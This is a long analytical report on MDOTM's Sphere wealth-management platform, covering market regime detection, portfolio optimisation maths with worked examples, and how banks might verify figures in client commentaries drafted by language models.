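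Other recent tests are mostly positive. Boukardagha (2026), in *Explainable Regime-Aware Investing*, reports a Sharpe ratio of 2.18 for a daily strategy, against 1.18 for US shares, and a largest loss of 5.43%, against 14.62%. The test period was favourable, because a largest loss of 14.62% for US shares means it can't have included early 2020, when they fell by about a third, or their decline of about a quarter in 2022. *Regimes Matter* (2026), in the *Financial Analysts Journal*, used much longer periods, 1990 to 2025 and 1928 to 2025. It defined regimes by the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices, and trained a neural network to choose portfolios for them. Taking regimes into account improved results in both periods.

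*Tactical Asset Allocation with Macroeconomic Regime Detection* (2025) compared its strategy with buying and holding and with a control that assigned regimes at random, and the strategy beat both. The control helps to show how much of the gain comes from the regime labels, since a strategy can look good merely because it spreads money across several assets and trades regularly.

*Switching between states and the COVID-19 turbulence* (Aarab, 2020) presents the strongest case that regimes can help forecast returns. It uses two observable states. In the normal state, ten-year US government bonds yield more than three-month bills. In the other, they yield less, which has often preceded recessions. Forecasts that worked differently in each state were worth 5.54% a year to an investor, compared with relying on the historical average return, after costs of 0.5% per trade. The same economic data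 without the two states added only 0.52%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the two states, the models cut shares from about 150% of the investor's wealth at the end of 2006 to almost zero a year later, before the worst of the financial crisis.

Much of the advantage came from recessions, and the United States had only six of them in Aarab's test period, from January 1980 to September 2020. The test also ended before the difficult case of 2023 and 2024, when US shares rose by more than 20% each year even though ten-year yields were below three-month yields for almost all of that time.

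### Late signals and false alarms

A manager still has to decide how high the probability of turbulence must be before trading. In the two-state example, suppose the bank reduces its shares whenever that probability passes 50%. If it starts at 13%, this rule would detect 29% of turbulent spells in their first month and raise a false alarm in 1% of calm months. Lowering the threshold to 25% would raise the detection rate to 41%, but false alarms would rise to more than 4% of calm months. No threshold eliminates both late detection and false alarms, and these figures assume that the model describes market behavior exactly.

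The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Regime Detection in Latent Factor Models* (Engelund, 2026) treats choosing it as a decision problem that weighs false alarms against delay and against choosing the wrong regime. Its method could beat simpler rules in simulated markets. A bank would have to set its own weights for these mistakes. Selling too late may be worse for a retired client drawing an income, while a client who pays tax on every sale has more to lose from false alarms.

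Another approach is to make the model slower to switch regimes. *Downside Risk Reduction Using Regime-Switching Signals* (2024) uses a jump model, which applies a penalty each time it changes state. A high penalty filters out brief market scares but delays the response to a real crisis.

Even with smoothing and a minimum stay in most states, Allain and Kogelbauer's model changed its label 112 times in 435 months, about once every four months. Crisis periods lasted 2.4 months on average, and only 16% of crisis months fell in a recession. Markets can be in trouble while the economy grows, so a crisis label outside a recession isn't always a mistake. But the model also labeled as crisis three months of 2022 that the researchers had chosen as examples of inflation. Those labels were clearly unhelpful because the model's rule for a crisis was to buy government bonds, which were falling along with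 shares that year.

Dividing money according to the probabilities reduced the harm from such errors. When Allain and Kogelbauer instead allocated the whole portfolio to whichever regime the model had selected, the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.81. Dividing by probability did better in all 60 combinations of models and rules they compared. This gives a committee using Sphere a reason to respond to a 60% chance of high risk with a moderate change.

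### How many regimes are there?

Two states may be too few. In a recession, government bonds often gain while shares fall, whereas high inflation can hurt both, so a manager can't decide where to put the money using a model with only one "bad" state. But models with more states are harder to estimate because they have more parameters. For a single return series, a two-state model has six: two means, two standard deviations and two probabilities of staying in the same state. A three-state model has 12 and a four-state model has 20, leaving aside the probabilities for the starting month.

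Researchers often choose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit to past data and penalises each extra parameter. Verma, Putri and Lesupi (2026) used it in *Regime-Based Portfolio Allocation Using Hidden Markov Models and Reinforcement Learning* to choose three states for a mix of US shares, government bonds and gold. Supriadi and Siswoyo also chose three states with it, but their results show that the score can't guarantee useful regimes. On average, Indonesian shares lost 1.2% in the months their model labelled bullish and gained 0.6% in the months it labelled sideways.

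Boukardagha argues that any fixed number of states is fragile because markets become more or less complicated over time, so the strategy regularly chooses the number again, according to how well models with different numbers of states predicted recent data. The states can also change meaning whenever the model learns from new data. For example, state 2 in May might resemble state 3 in June, or a mixture of June's states 2 and 3. Boukardagha handles this by matching each new state to the most similar one in a stored set.

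The matching method can affect returns as much as the number of states. Allain and Kogelbauer ran the same four-state model on the same data with three ways of fixing what the states meant, and got Sharpe ratios of 1.19, 0.98 and 0.83. The best version classified 22.5% of all months as crisis, and the worst only 4.8%. Sphere's categories of low, medium and high risk would raise the same questions about whether "high risk" in 2026 means what it meant in 2022, and what MDOTM does with the old labels when it retrains the model.

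### Managing risk without forecasting returns

Besides describing risk, MDOTM advertises "superior alpha" in another product entry on The Wealth Mosaic, meaning better returns than the risk alone would explain, but it gives no figures. Sphere's detection of market regimes could be valuable to a bank even if that claim were wrong.

In the two-state example, the 8% loss in April is a much more reliable guide to future risk than to future returns. The model's forecast of the monthly standard deviation for shares rises from 3.8% for April to 6.1% for May. The monthly standard deviation of a balanced portfolio with 60% in shares and the rest in cash would therefore rise from 2.3% to 3.6%. To bring it back to 2.3%, the manager would have to cut shares to 38%. This calculation works even if shares have the same expected return in both states. The client gets a steadier level of risk and may be less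 tempted to sell everything at the bottom of the market.

The evidence that detecting regimes reduces risk is better than the evidence that it raises returns. *Downside Risk Reduction Using Regime-Switching Signals* tested, over 1990 to 2023, strategies that were always either fully invested or out of the market. After including trading costs and a one-day delay, it found substantially lower volatility and smaller maximum losses. In a cautious portfolio of seven assets, Allain and Kogelbauer's regime model earned 5.94% a year, almost the same as the 6.01% from holding all seven equally, but its largest loss was 7.3% instead of 24.5%.

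Some of that protection came from the cautious portfolio's bond holdings rather than from timing. It held about 46% in government bonds even during expansions, so it would have lost less than the equal mix in most crises anyway. A stricter test would compare the regime strategy with a fixed portfolio that had the same average holdings. When the researchers used more aggressive portfolios for the same regimes, the largest loss rose to as much as 35.6%, which was worse than the equal mix's largest loss.

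Contracts also limit how a bank can respond to a warning. If the mandate requires at least 55% in shares, the manager in the example can't go down to 38%. Cutting from 60% to 55% would reduce risk by less than a quarter as much as cutting to 38%.

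## How software turns views into portfolios

A forecast of turbulence or a committee's belief that shares are expensive affects clients only after someone turns it into portfolio weights and trades. In Sphere, Portfolio Studio does this by building and rebalancing portfolios from the platform's signals and the manager's own views, according to The Next Web's *London’s MDOTM raises $27M to put AI inside wealth managers* (2026). Managers who don't want to enter a view can use MDOTM's forecasts for asset classes, sectors and markets, which it calls Sphere's Market View.

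The manager also sets the limits. These include minimum and maximum weights for individual holdings, and risk limits such as value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example in one month out of 20, according to The Wealth Mosaic's entry on the product. Finovate's *AI-Driven Investment Platform MDOTM Raises $27 Million* (2026) adds that the software rebalances thousands of portfolios "with controlled tracking error". MDOTM's Peter Zangari told AI Street that the software can exclude sectors or add environmental and social criteria for particular clients.

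MDOTM calls the engine an "AI optimizer". The company does not appear to have published what the engine optimises, how it converts a view into an expected return, how it estimates risk, or whether it accounts for taxes and trading costs. The mathematics below is standard in the industry, but Portfolio Studio may work differently.

### Markowitz's problem

Harry Markowitz, then a 25-year-old graduate student, published the basic method in 1952. Boyd, Johansson and colleagues (2024), in *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy*, call it the dominant quantitative way of building portfolios in practice. A common version is to choose the weights w that maximise

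μ'w − (λ/2) w'Σw

Here w is a list with one weight for each asset, and μ is a list of the assets' expected returns above cash. The expression μ'w multiplies each weight by its asset's expected return and adds up the results to get the portfolio's expected return. Σ is the covariance matrix, a grid that records how much each asset's return varies and how closely each pair moves together. The expression w'Σw gives the portfolio's variance, which is the square of its volatility. λ sets how heavily risk counts against return, so a cautious client has a higher λ.

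Suppose shares have a volatility of 16% a year and bonds 5%, with a correlation of 0.2, which means a weak tendency to rise and fall together. A portfolio with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds then has a variance of

0.6² × 0.16² + 0.4² × 0.05² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.16 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0104

and a volatility of 10.2%. These inputs are realistic. Edén Wallberg and Karolin (2026), in *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns*, measured 19% for a fund of large US shares, 5% for a US bond fund and 11% for a 60/40 mix of the two between 2005 and 2025.

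The software searches only among portfolios that meet a set of constraints. The weights must add up to 100%, most bank clients can't hold negative amounts of an asset, and each mandate adds its own limits.

### Small errors, extreme weights

The weak point is μ. Take two share funds, one European and one American, each with a volatility of 16% and a correlation of 0.9. If λ is 2.5 and the client must invest everything in these two funds, the best weight for the first is

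½ + (μ₁ − μ₂) / (2λσ²(1 − ρ))

where σ is the volatility and ρ the correlation. With equal forecasts, the answer is 50% in each. If the first fund's forecast is half a percentage point higher, the split becomes 89% to 11%. With a full point, it becomes 128% to −28%, so the client would have to bet against the second fund and put the proceeds into the first.

The two funds are so alike that swapping one for the other adds little risk, so a small difference in expected return makes the formula shift a large share of the money to the higher-returning fund. But nobody can estimate that difference accurately. Even 20 years of past returns would leave a standard error of 1.6 percentage points a year, more than three times the half-point that moved the weight from 50% to 89%.

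Limits on the weights help a lot. Boyd and colleagues tested several versions of the method on 74 large US shares over about 17 years.

| Method | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.66 | 50.5% |
| Markowitz with only a risk limit | 0.19 | 78.9% |
| The same, with limits on each weight | 1.69 | 30.0% |
| With further limits and an allowance for forecast errors | 4.32 | 7.0% |

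Boyd and colleagues made their forecasts by adding noise to the returns that actually followed, so that the forecasts had the right direction 52.1% of the time, and they used only companies with data for the whole period. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an optimiser beats equal weights with real forecasts, but it does show how badly the unprotected method can perform even with useful ones. Client limits make a portfolio manager's work tedious, but they also protect clients from the optimiser's mistakes.

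The method's early failures still affect its reputation. *Making portfolio optimisation understandable for humans*, a BNP Paribas Asset Management paper that promotes the firm's own solution, says that practitioners often treat optimisers as black boxes and that few have adopted them.

### Blending a view with the market

Fischer Black and Robert Litterman, working at Goldman Sachs around 1990, found a way to avoid forecasting every return from scratch. Their method runs Markowitz's problem backwards. It assumes that the portfolio held by the market as a whole is a sensible one, and works out which expected returns would justify it:

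π = λΣw(market)

If the market portfolio is 60% shares and 40% bonds, and λ is again 2.5, the implied returns above cash are 4.0% for shares and 0.49% for bonds. An investor with no views uses these and ends up with the market's weights. An investor with a view blends it in:

μ* = [(τΣ)⁻¹ + P'Ω⁻¹P]⁻¹ [(τΣ)⁻¹π + P'Ω⁻¹q]

P identifies which assets the view concerns, q is the return the view predicts, and Ω is the uncertainty of the view. The small number τ sets the uncertainty of the market-implied returns. The formula averages the view and the market-implied returns, giving less weight to whichever is less certain.

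Suppose the committee thinks shares are expensive. The market-implied returns have shares beating bonds by 3.51% a year, but the committee expects only 2.51%. The view compares shares with bonds, so P is (1, −1). With a single view, the blended lead of shares over bonds is the market's 3.51% moved part of the way towards 2.51%, and the fraction of the way is

c = τPΣP' / (τPΣP' + Ω)

which acts as the committee's confidence. Putting the blended returns into Markowitz's problem, with the same Σ, gives these portfolios:

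| Confidence | Blended lead of shares over bonds | Weight in shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.51% | 60% |
| 31% | 3.20% | 55% |
| 50% | 3.01% | 52% |
| 100% | 2.51% | 44% |

A cut from 60% to 55% therefore corresponds to a one-point view held with 31% confidence. No committee knows its confidence that precisely, yet the confidence level affects the portfolio as much as the view does. The method's advantage is that uncertainty moves the portfolio back toward a diversified one rather than toward an extreme one. It also doesn't change the weight of any asset the committee has no opinion about, unless that asset moves with those in the view.

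MDOTM does not appear to have said whether users specify how confident they are in their views, or what starting point the software blends those views with. A bank considering Portfolio Studio could find out by entering slightly different versions of the same view and checking how much the portfolio weights change.

### How far a tracking-error limit reaches

Many mandates also limit how far a portfolio may stray from its benchmark, which can be a market index or the firm's own model portfolio. With b for the benchmark's weights, the expected tracking error is

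√((w − b)'Σ(w − b))

For a shift between shares and bonds, this is the size of the shift multiplied by the volatility of the gap between their returns. With the volatilities and correlation used above, that gap has a volatility of

√(16² + 5² − 2 × 0.2 × 16 × 5) ≈ 15.8%

Moving five percentage points between bonds and shares adds about 0.79% of tracking error (0.05 × 15.8%), so a 1% limit allows a shift of about 6.3 points.

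The limit on tracking error can matter more than the forecast. At 50% confidence, the committee's view implied cutting shares by eight points, which would bring tracking error to 1.27%. Under a 1% limit, the software would stop cutting at 53.7% in shares, even if the committee were entirely sure of its view.

Exclusions use up part of the 1% tracking error allowance. Suppose energy companies make up 5% of the shares, or 3% of a 60/40 portfolio, and the gap between their return and that of other shares has a volatility of 20%. A client who excludes them starts with a tracking error of 0.6%. If that gap is uncorrelated with the gap between share and bond returns, the squares of the two tracking errors add up, which leaves √(1² − 0.6²) = 0.8% for the house view. This client can follow the committee for only about 5.1 points.

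These figures all depend on risk estimates, which change with the market regime. If the volatility of shares rises to 30%, the same five-point position has a tracking error of 1.47%, and the portfolio breaks its 1% limit even though no one has traded.

### One view, thousands of accounts

The software applies a view across a bank by solving the problem once for each account. Each calculation uses the same expected returns and covariance matrix, but the account's own current holdings, purchase prices and limits. BlackRock's *The model shelf dilemma* recommends this approach, using a few core models and building each client's constraints into the calculation rather than adding more templates for special cases.

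Computers do this quickly. In 1963, a problem with 100 assets took an IBM 7090 computer 33 minutes. Boyd and colleagues solved 4,436 problems with 74 shares in 104 seconds on a laptop, so 2,000 accounts of that size would take about 47 seconds. In a joint announcement, WealthAi and MDOTM (2025) claim that Sphere can rebalance hundreds of customised portfolios in seconds. That is plausible, but this speed doesn't set Sphere apart. When Zangari compares weeks before with seconds now, the weeks seem to cover a whole manual process and the seconds only the calculation, without the approvals and orders that follow it.

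Taxes count as a cost of selling. If the shares in a $100,000 account have tripled in value since the client bought them, cutting them from 60% to 55% of the account means selling $5,000 of shares, of which $3,333 is profit. At a tax rate of 20%, the client owes $667. Most of that tax would fall due eventually anyway, but paying it a year later would save about $27 at 4% interest.

At 31% confidence, going from 60% to 55% improves the value of Markowitz's formula by less than 0.01% a year, or about $8 on this account, because the client gives up nearly as much expected return as the lower risk is worth. Software that counted tax would not sell the client's shares. If the committee were certain of its view, the same move would be worth $42, and selling would barely make sense.

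Minimum trades are harder mathematically. Markowitz's problem with ordinary limits is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a second-best answer. A rule such as "hold nothing, or at least 0.1%" breaks that property, and solving the problem can take minutes instead of a fraction of a second. Boyd and colleagues describe a shortcut in which the software solves the problem without the rule, uses the answer to decide which small holdings to drop and which to raise to the minimum, then solves again with those decisions fixed. The result meets the rule but may not be the best possible portfolio.

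All of this is available elsewhere. MSCI's *Barra® Open Optimizer* offers tax-aware strategies, minimum thresholds and rounding to tradable lots. In October, Almazora (2026) reported in *Fintech bytes* that 55ip, Vise and Syntax were introducing tax-smart tools for advisers who run portfolios across many client accounts.

### When limits conflict

Sometimes no portfolio meets every condition. Suppose a client's mandate requires at least 55% in shares, and the bank wants the monthly value-at-risk to stay below 5%. In normal conditions a 60/40 portfolio complies, since it should lose more than about 4.8% in only one month out of 20. If the volatility of shares then rises to 30%, even a portfolio with 55% in shares and the rest in cash has a value-at-risk of 7.8%, so the software can't satisfy both limits.

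Boyd and colleagues note that such conflicts are most frequent when markets are under stress, which is when managers have the least time to sort them out. They recommend treating some limits as soft. For a soft limit, the software subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the breach:

γ × max(0, risk − limit)

A high γ makes breaches rare and small. The limits in the client's contract and the ban on negative holdings should stay hard, but the bank can soften the limits it sets for its own purposes. In this example, the software would keep 55% in shares, reduce risk elsewhere and report that value-at-risk was still too high.

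Someone has to rank the limits in advance in case a portfolio can't meet them all, and that ranking depends more on the clients than on mathematics. MDOTM does not appear to have said whether Portfolio Studio then relaxes a limit, refuses to produce a portfolio or hands the account to a person. At a bank with 2,000 accounts, a sudden rise in volatility could cause this conflict in hundreds of them on the same day.

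### Optimisers against simple rules

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) is the classic challenge to portfolio optimisation. It compared 14 optimising models with a rule that puts the same amount into every asset. Across seven datasets, no model was consistently better on the Sharpe ratio, turnover or the certain return an investor would accept in place of the risky one. Equal weights need no forecasts, so they contain no forecasting errors. In simulations based on US shares, the optimising models needed about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months, or 500 years, with 50.

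*In Defense of Optimization* (2010), by Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington, replied that the inputs were at fault. The models had estimated expected returns from the previous five or ten years, which no sensible investor would do. Kritzman and his colleagues found that optimised portfolios did beat equally weighted ones when the inputs came from longer histories, or were merely plausible assumptions. Their argument fits Portfolio Studio fairly well, since a committee can reject an absurd forecast before it reaches the optimiser.

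*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the original test on six datasets with returns up to 2023. Optimisers and other alternatives had significantly better Sharpe ratios than equal weighting in 19 of 72 comparisons, against five in the original study. Luck alone would produce about seven at the paper's significance threshold, so some of the wins are probably real. But no method won everywhere, and the winners changed with the dataset and the measure.

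Heavy trading is part of the problem. On US industry portfolios, the basic optimiser's monthly turnover averaged 154 times the portfolio's value, more than any client could finance. Banning negative holdings cut turnover to 0.19 times the portfolio's value, but the portfolio still had a significantly lower Sharpe ratio than an equally weighted one.

*Enhancing Markowitz's Portfolio Selection Paradigm with Machine Learning* (López de Prado, Simonian and colleagues, 2024) proposes using machine learning to supply better estimates for Markowitz's problem. Machine learning can also replace the problem altogether. Guidolin and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the portfolio weights directly, without a separate forecasting step.

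The results so far depend heavily on the test. Luxembourg School of Business' *Crash-testing AI portfolio strategies* describes a 2025 study by Penayo, Pribicevic and Novak of 111 NASDAQ shares. In the main scenario, from 2000 to 2019, an optimiser with machine-learning forecasts earned 19.9% a year, against 17.0% for equal weights. When the researchers changed the training period and the choice of shares, the machine-learning version earned 14.7% a year in one variation and 17.2% in the other, and in both it lost to the same optimiser using plain historical averages. It was also the most volatile of the six strategies. Even the 17.0% from equal weights is far above the return on US shares as a whole in those years, which suggests that the sample favoured companies that went on to succeed.

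Hierarchical risk parity performed more consistently in that study. It groups assets that move together and spreads risk across the groups without forecasting returns. *Portfolio Optimisation with Causal Networks* (2026) added a map of the links between assets to this method. The map made results worse on the original data and better on new data in three of four settings, so its benefit is hard to rely on.

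Other recent tests are just as mixed:

- In *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026), AI agents chose the shares before an optimiser set the weights. Eleven of 15 combinations beat equal weights from November 2023 to April 2024, and ten of 15 did so over a longer period that began in October 2021. The first period is only six months long.
- *Revisiting the Structure of Trend Premia* (2025) optimised the mix of several trend-following strategies. Over four three-year periods, the optimised mix did worse than an equal one every time.
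- *Multi-period Value-at-Risk Constrained Portfolio Optimization via DC Programming* (2026) limited value-at-risk directly. On NASDAQ shares, its portfolios had higher Sharpe ratios than equal weights but also larger falls, so the limit didn't deliver the control of losses that a client might expect from it.

Edén Wallberg and Karolin ran the test closest to a bank's work. They used a handful of US exchange-traded funds, banned borrowing and bets against assets, and traded monthly, including trading costs. Their proposed portfolios beat the 60/40 mix, including some that used only three funds and no return forecasts. They didn't tune the settings to the period, but they found the portfolios by running backtests over it.

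### Better returns or better work

A bank could have good reasons to buy Portfolio Studio even if it got no extra return from it. Suppose its staff need nine weeks to update 2,000 accounts by hand after the committee cuts the allocation to shares by five percentage points. Over nine weeks, the gap between the returns of shares and bonds has a standard deviation of about 6.6%, so the first and last clients updated, with identical mandates, would typically end up about 0.33% apart, or $330 on a $100,000 account. That difference is roughly 40 times the yearly benefit of the cut at 31% confidence.

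Trading every account on the same day removes this gap, so clients who signed the same contract get the same result. It doesn't raise the average return, because the last client in the queue is as likely to gain from the delay as to lose. Regular rebalancing also keeps risk near the level the client chose. Edén Wallberg and Karolin calculate that a 60/40 portfolio bought in 2005 and never rebalanced would have had 86% in shares by the end of 2025, with a volatility that year of 11% instead of 8%.

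To test whether the software improves returns, a bank could give the same views and limits to Portfolio Studio and to a simple rule, such as moving every account halfway to the new model weights, and compare the results after tax and costs. Because both would use the same views, the quality of the forecasts wouldn't affect the comparison. A lead of 0.1 percentage points a year could take a century to prove, for the same reason a mandate's record takes so long to become convincing. Savings on tax and trading costs would show up much sooner in the bank's own trade records.

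Speed and consistency are easier to measure. The bank could introduce the software for a randomly chosen half of its accounts and record the time from the committee's decision to the last completed trade, including corrections by staff. It could also count breaches of client limits and compare the spread of returns among clients with the same mandate. MSCI already sells a tool that monitors differences between a firm's house view, each client's target and the actual portfolio. A few quarters of data would give a clear answer, but MDOTM does not appear to have published such figures from any client.

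## 2023 to 2025: language models write the client commentary

MDOTM began automating client commentary in 2023. After Portfolio Studio adjusts 2,000 accounts, the bank still has to explain the changes to each client. A single paragraph sent to everyone would be wrong for any client whose limits or exclusions led to different trades, and writing 2,000 separate letters by hand would take weeks.

### From ChatGPT to StoryFolio

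In May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, MDOTM (2023) announced that it was connecting Sphere to OpenAI's technology. Sphere would supply its metrics and "explainability data", and ChatGPT would turn them into commentary on a portfolio's positioning, risk and return. The feature was meant for investment staff, and Migliore said it would give portfolio managers a more complete picture of what drives a portfolio's positioning.

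StoryFolio followed in July 2024 and also writes for clients. According to MDOTM (2024), it produces client reports, emails and factsheets in multiple languages, and a firm can set the market view behind the text for a whole asset class or a single security. MDOTM said firms in the US, the UK and the EU were already using it but did not name them.

In July 2025 MDOTM also began selling Sphere through WealthAi, a London company founded in 2023 that runs a marketplace of AI tools for wealth managers. WealthAi's customers could now use Sphere inside its software. In the companies' joint announcement, WealthAi's chief executive, Jason Nabi, said Sphere had "incredibly impressed" external asset managers, which are independent firms that manage money their clients keep at a private bank. The companies gave no figures on how many used it.

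Such firms may have few people who can judge an AI tool. In a 2024 EY survey, more than 40% of investment managers thought they were lagging in using AI and only 5% put themselves at the forefront, according to Finovate's *MDOTM Partners with WealthAI, Issues Report with EY on AI*. Customers who know less about language models depend more on the vendor's built-in controls. Sphere won the fintech showcase at Morningstar's 2025 investment conference, but MDOTM (2025) mentioned no test of the accuracy of Sphere's commentaries when announcing the award.

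### What "controlled" might mean

MDOTM says StoryFolio combines "analytical AI", the models that make forecasts and build portfolios, with "generative AI", a language model that comments on the results. Migliore told Born2Invest that the language model also explains "why the portfolio rebalances automatically". If the two are as separate as this suggests, errors in the commentary could mislead clients but couldn't trigger trades.

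MDOTM advertised a "Controlled Generative AI layer designed to write financially accurate text" but did not explain what "controlled" meant. The control could be a template with blanks for the model to fill, an instruction to use only the data supplied, a program that checks the draft, or a person who reads it. MDOTM does not appear to have published which of these StoryFolio uses, which language model now writes the text, or how often a draft contains a mistake. Its product entry on The Wealth Mosaic describes the commentaries as "reliable" but gives no error rate.

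The role of human reviewers is also unclear. The Next Web reported that Sphere writes client reports "on its own", and a few lines later that StoryFolio "drafts" them. It also reported that MDOTM responds to sceptical institutions by keeping humans in charge and showing how the AI reaches its conclusions. A bank can add its own approval step whatever the software does, and it has good reason to, because it answers to regulators for what it sends to clients.

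### Did bonds help?

A commentary usually has to explain why a portfolio did better or worse than its benchmark, based on a calculation called performance attribution. A small example shows how easily the written explanation can be wrong even when the figures are right.

Suppose a portfolio holds 65% in shares and 35% in bonds, while its benchmark holds 60% and 40%. Over the quarter, shares return 4% and bonds lose 1%. The portfolio earns 0.65 × 4% − 0.35 × 1% = 2.25%, and the benchmark earns 2.00%. To divide the lead of 0.25 points between shares and bonds, a common method, published by Gary Brinson and Nimrod Fachler in 1985, calculates for each

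(w − b) × (r − R)

where w is the asset's weight in the portfolio, b its weight in the benchmark, r its return and R the return of the whole benchmark.

| | Return | Contribution to the portfolio's return | Effect of the different weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 4% | +2.60 | +0.10 |
| Bonds | −1% | −0.35 | +0.15 |
| Total | | +2.25 | +0.25 |

Bonds lowered the portfolio's return by 0.35 points, but the manager held fewer of them than the benchmark did, and that decision added 0.15 points. So "bonds helped" is true of the manager's decision but false of the bonds the client owned. A client whose statement shows a loss on every bond fund will reasonably read it as a claim about those bonds.

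The 0.15 depends on the method too. A 1986 variant leaves out R and multiplies the difference in weights by the asset's own return. It gives bonds +0.05 and shares +0.20, which also add up to 0.25. A language model trained on descriptions of both methods could mix them in one paragraph, so the bank has to choose one and give the model only that method's results.

### Can the model do the sums?

*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three language models get calculations of this kind right. It compared their answers to financial problems, such as year-over-year changes, profit margins and earnings per share, with those of a Python program.

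| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Python code | 100 of 100 |
| gpt-5, with minimal reasoning | 49 of 50 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72 of 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 29 of 100 |

The mistakes looked plausible. Mistral-7B turned a fall of 9.44% into a rise of 6.83%. Ministral's wrong answers about changes all lacked the minus sign, an error that would turn a negative contribution of 0.35 points from bonds into a positive one. The marking was also lenient for this purpose, because it counted any answer within 0.1 of the correct one as right. A model could have reported the 0.15 from the example as 0.05 and passed.

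Annual reports are closer to the material that real commentaries use. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed figures from sentences in the annual reports of large US companies and asked models to restore them from the accompanying tables. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well overall but got 10–20% of multi-step calculations wrong, and smaller open models scored close to zero on the hardest ones. A model can score well overall despite this weakness because hard cases are rare. Of the 300 answerable figures in the pilot study, 212 could be read straight from a table and only eight needed three or more measures or a chain of calculations.

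Apart from the Python program, these are all models from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 should make fewer mistakes. But even at gpt-5's rate of one error in 50, a letter with five calculated figures has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one wrong figure, if the errors are independent. A bank sending 2,000 such letters would send about 190 with a wrong figure.

Copying a figure is much easier for a language model than calculating or remembering one. When Rajpurohit and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for ten current share prices from memory, its answers were off by 210% on average, and its figures for Amazon and Alphabet matched prices from before those companies split their shares. Given the live prices, it reproduced all ten exactly. It therefore makes sense to have ordinary code calculate every figure and the model write the sentences around them.

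### From the figures to an approved letter

The process starts with the bank's records of holdings, trades and prices. Code calculates the returns and the attribution, then stores each result as a separate entry labelled with its meaning. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposes a format with an identifier, what the number measures, who or what it concerns, the period, the value and the unit. In the example, one entry would record bonds, contribution to return, third quarter, −0.35, percentage points. A second entry for bonds would hold the +0.15 under a different name.

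The language model receives these entries along with the house view and instructions. Rajpurohit and colleagues told theirs to use only the facts supplied, cite the identifier of each one, copy numbers exactly, write three to six sentences and give no advice. A bank would add its own rules about tone and banned phrases. It should also supply the reason for each trade, because otherwise the model's explanation will be a guess.

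A separate program then checks the draft. In Solatorio's design, the model attaches an identifier to each number, and the program that displays the text looks up the entry for that identifier and compares the two values. Only that program can mark a number as verified, so the model can't do it by writing "verified" in the text. Numbers without an identifier stay unmarked.

The bank has to decide what counts as a match. Solatorio's options include exact equality, equality after rounding, and a margin of error for figures introduced by a word such as "about". The rounding rule can let errors through, because it rounds both the number in the draft and the true value. If the bank allows rounding to whole percentages, a draft that gives the portfolio's 2.25% return as 1.6% will pass, since both round to 2%. The client would then read that the portfolio had fallen short of its 2.00% benchmark when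 it had beaten it.

Another check, used by the report-writing system in *FinNextAssist* (2026), tests whether components add up to the stated total. If a draft said that shares added 2.60 points and bonds 0.35, for a total of 2.25, the system would send the passage back because the sum is 2.95. After two rounds of revision, it marks anything still unproven as unsupported. Rajpurohit and colleagues allow one retry, then replace the draft with standard sentences that code fills in from the figures. Clients may find those sentences dull, but a bank can send them with little risk.

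Finally, a person reads and approves the draft, ideally with each number linked to its source. Reviewers should still read the words around the verified numbers. Solatorio warns that people may take a verification mark as a guarantee that the whole text is right, when it means only that a number matches a record.

### Errors that pass the checks

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) sorts the causes of invented content into the model, the data and the context. The distinction is useful to a bank because checking numbers mainly catches the model's mistakes and is much less effective against wrong data or correct data in the wrong place.

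Rajpurohit and colleagues ran into both problems in live tests. When they asked their system how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed, it gave correctly calculated figures for AMD, a rival chipmaker, under NVIDIA's name and left out margins. A sample file of AMD data was still connected to the system. The checking program approved the answer because every number matched an entry. When they next asked about the tone of Alphabet's annual report, the system reused the AMD data from its memory and answered partly with revenue growth.

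A similar fault at a bank could put one client's returns in another client's letter. To prevent it, the checking program has to compare the client, account and period as well as the value. It also has to check that the letter is complete, because a letter can be accurate in every statement and still leave out the quarter's largest loss.

Errors in the source data are harder to catch. Rajpurohit and colleagues took 60 questions about company filings and changed one figure in each supporting passage, for example by multiplying it by 1.18. They sampled five answers from Mistral-7B for each question. The majority answer was right half the time with the original passages and never with the altered ones, yet the five answers agreed with one another slightly more often when the passages were altered. Agreement between repeated drafts is therefore a poor sign of accuracy when they all rely on the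 same wrong figure.

In the same experiment, a program that compared the answers with the altered passages caught 35% of the errors, while one that used the originals caught 77%. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, a model that reasons before answering, the shares were 68% and 90% on 40 questions. The higher figures are upper limits, because the researchers knew which passage was correct. A bank doesn't know whether Sphere's data is correct, but it can compare the data with the records of the custodian, the institution that holds the client's assets. Checking the letter against Sphere's own database won't reveal that the database has an out-of-date price for a bond fund.

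The largest gap is in sentences without numbers, such as "Bonds helped", because they give a number checker nothing to look up. A second language model could compare the sentence with the attribution entries, but it might misread "helped" in the same way as the first. Banning the word is more reliable. The bank could have code choose between two required phrases, one for an asset's contribution to return and one for the effect of holding more or less of it than the benchmark.

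### How much time it saves

MDOTM claims on The Wealth Mosaic that Sphere can write hundreds of commentaries "in a matter of minutes". Language models are fast enough for that, but the claim doesn't cover the time a bank needs to check them. Neither MDOTM nor any of its clients appears to have published the hours spent on commentaries before and after StoryFolio.

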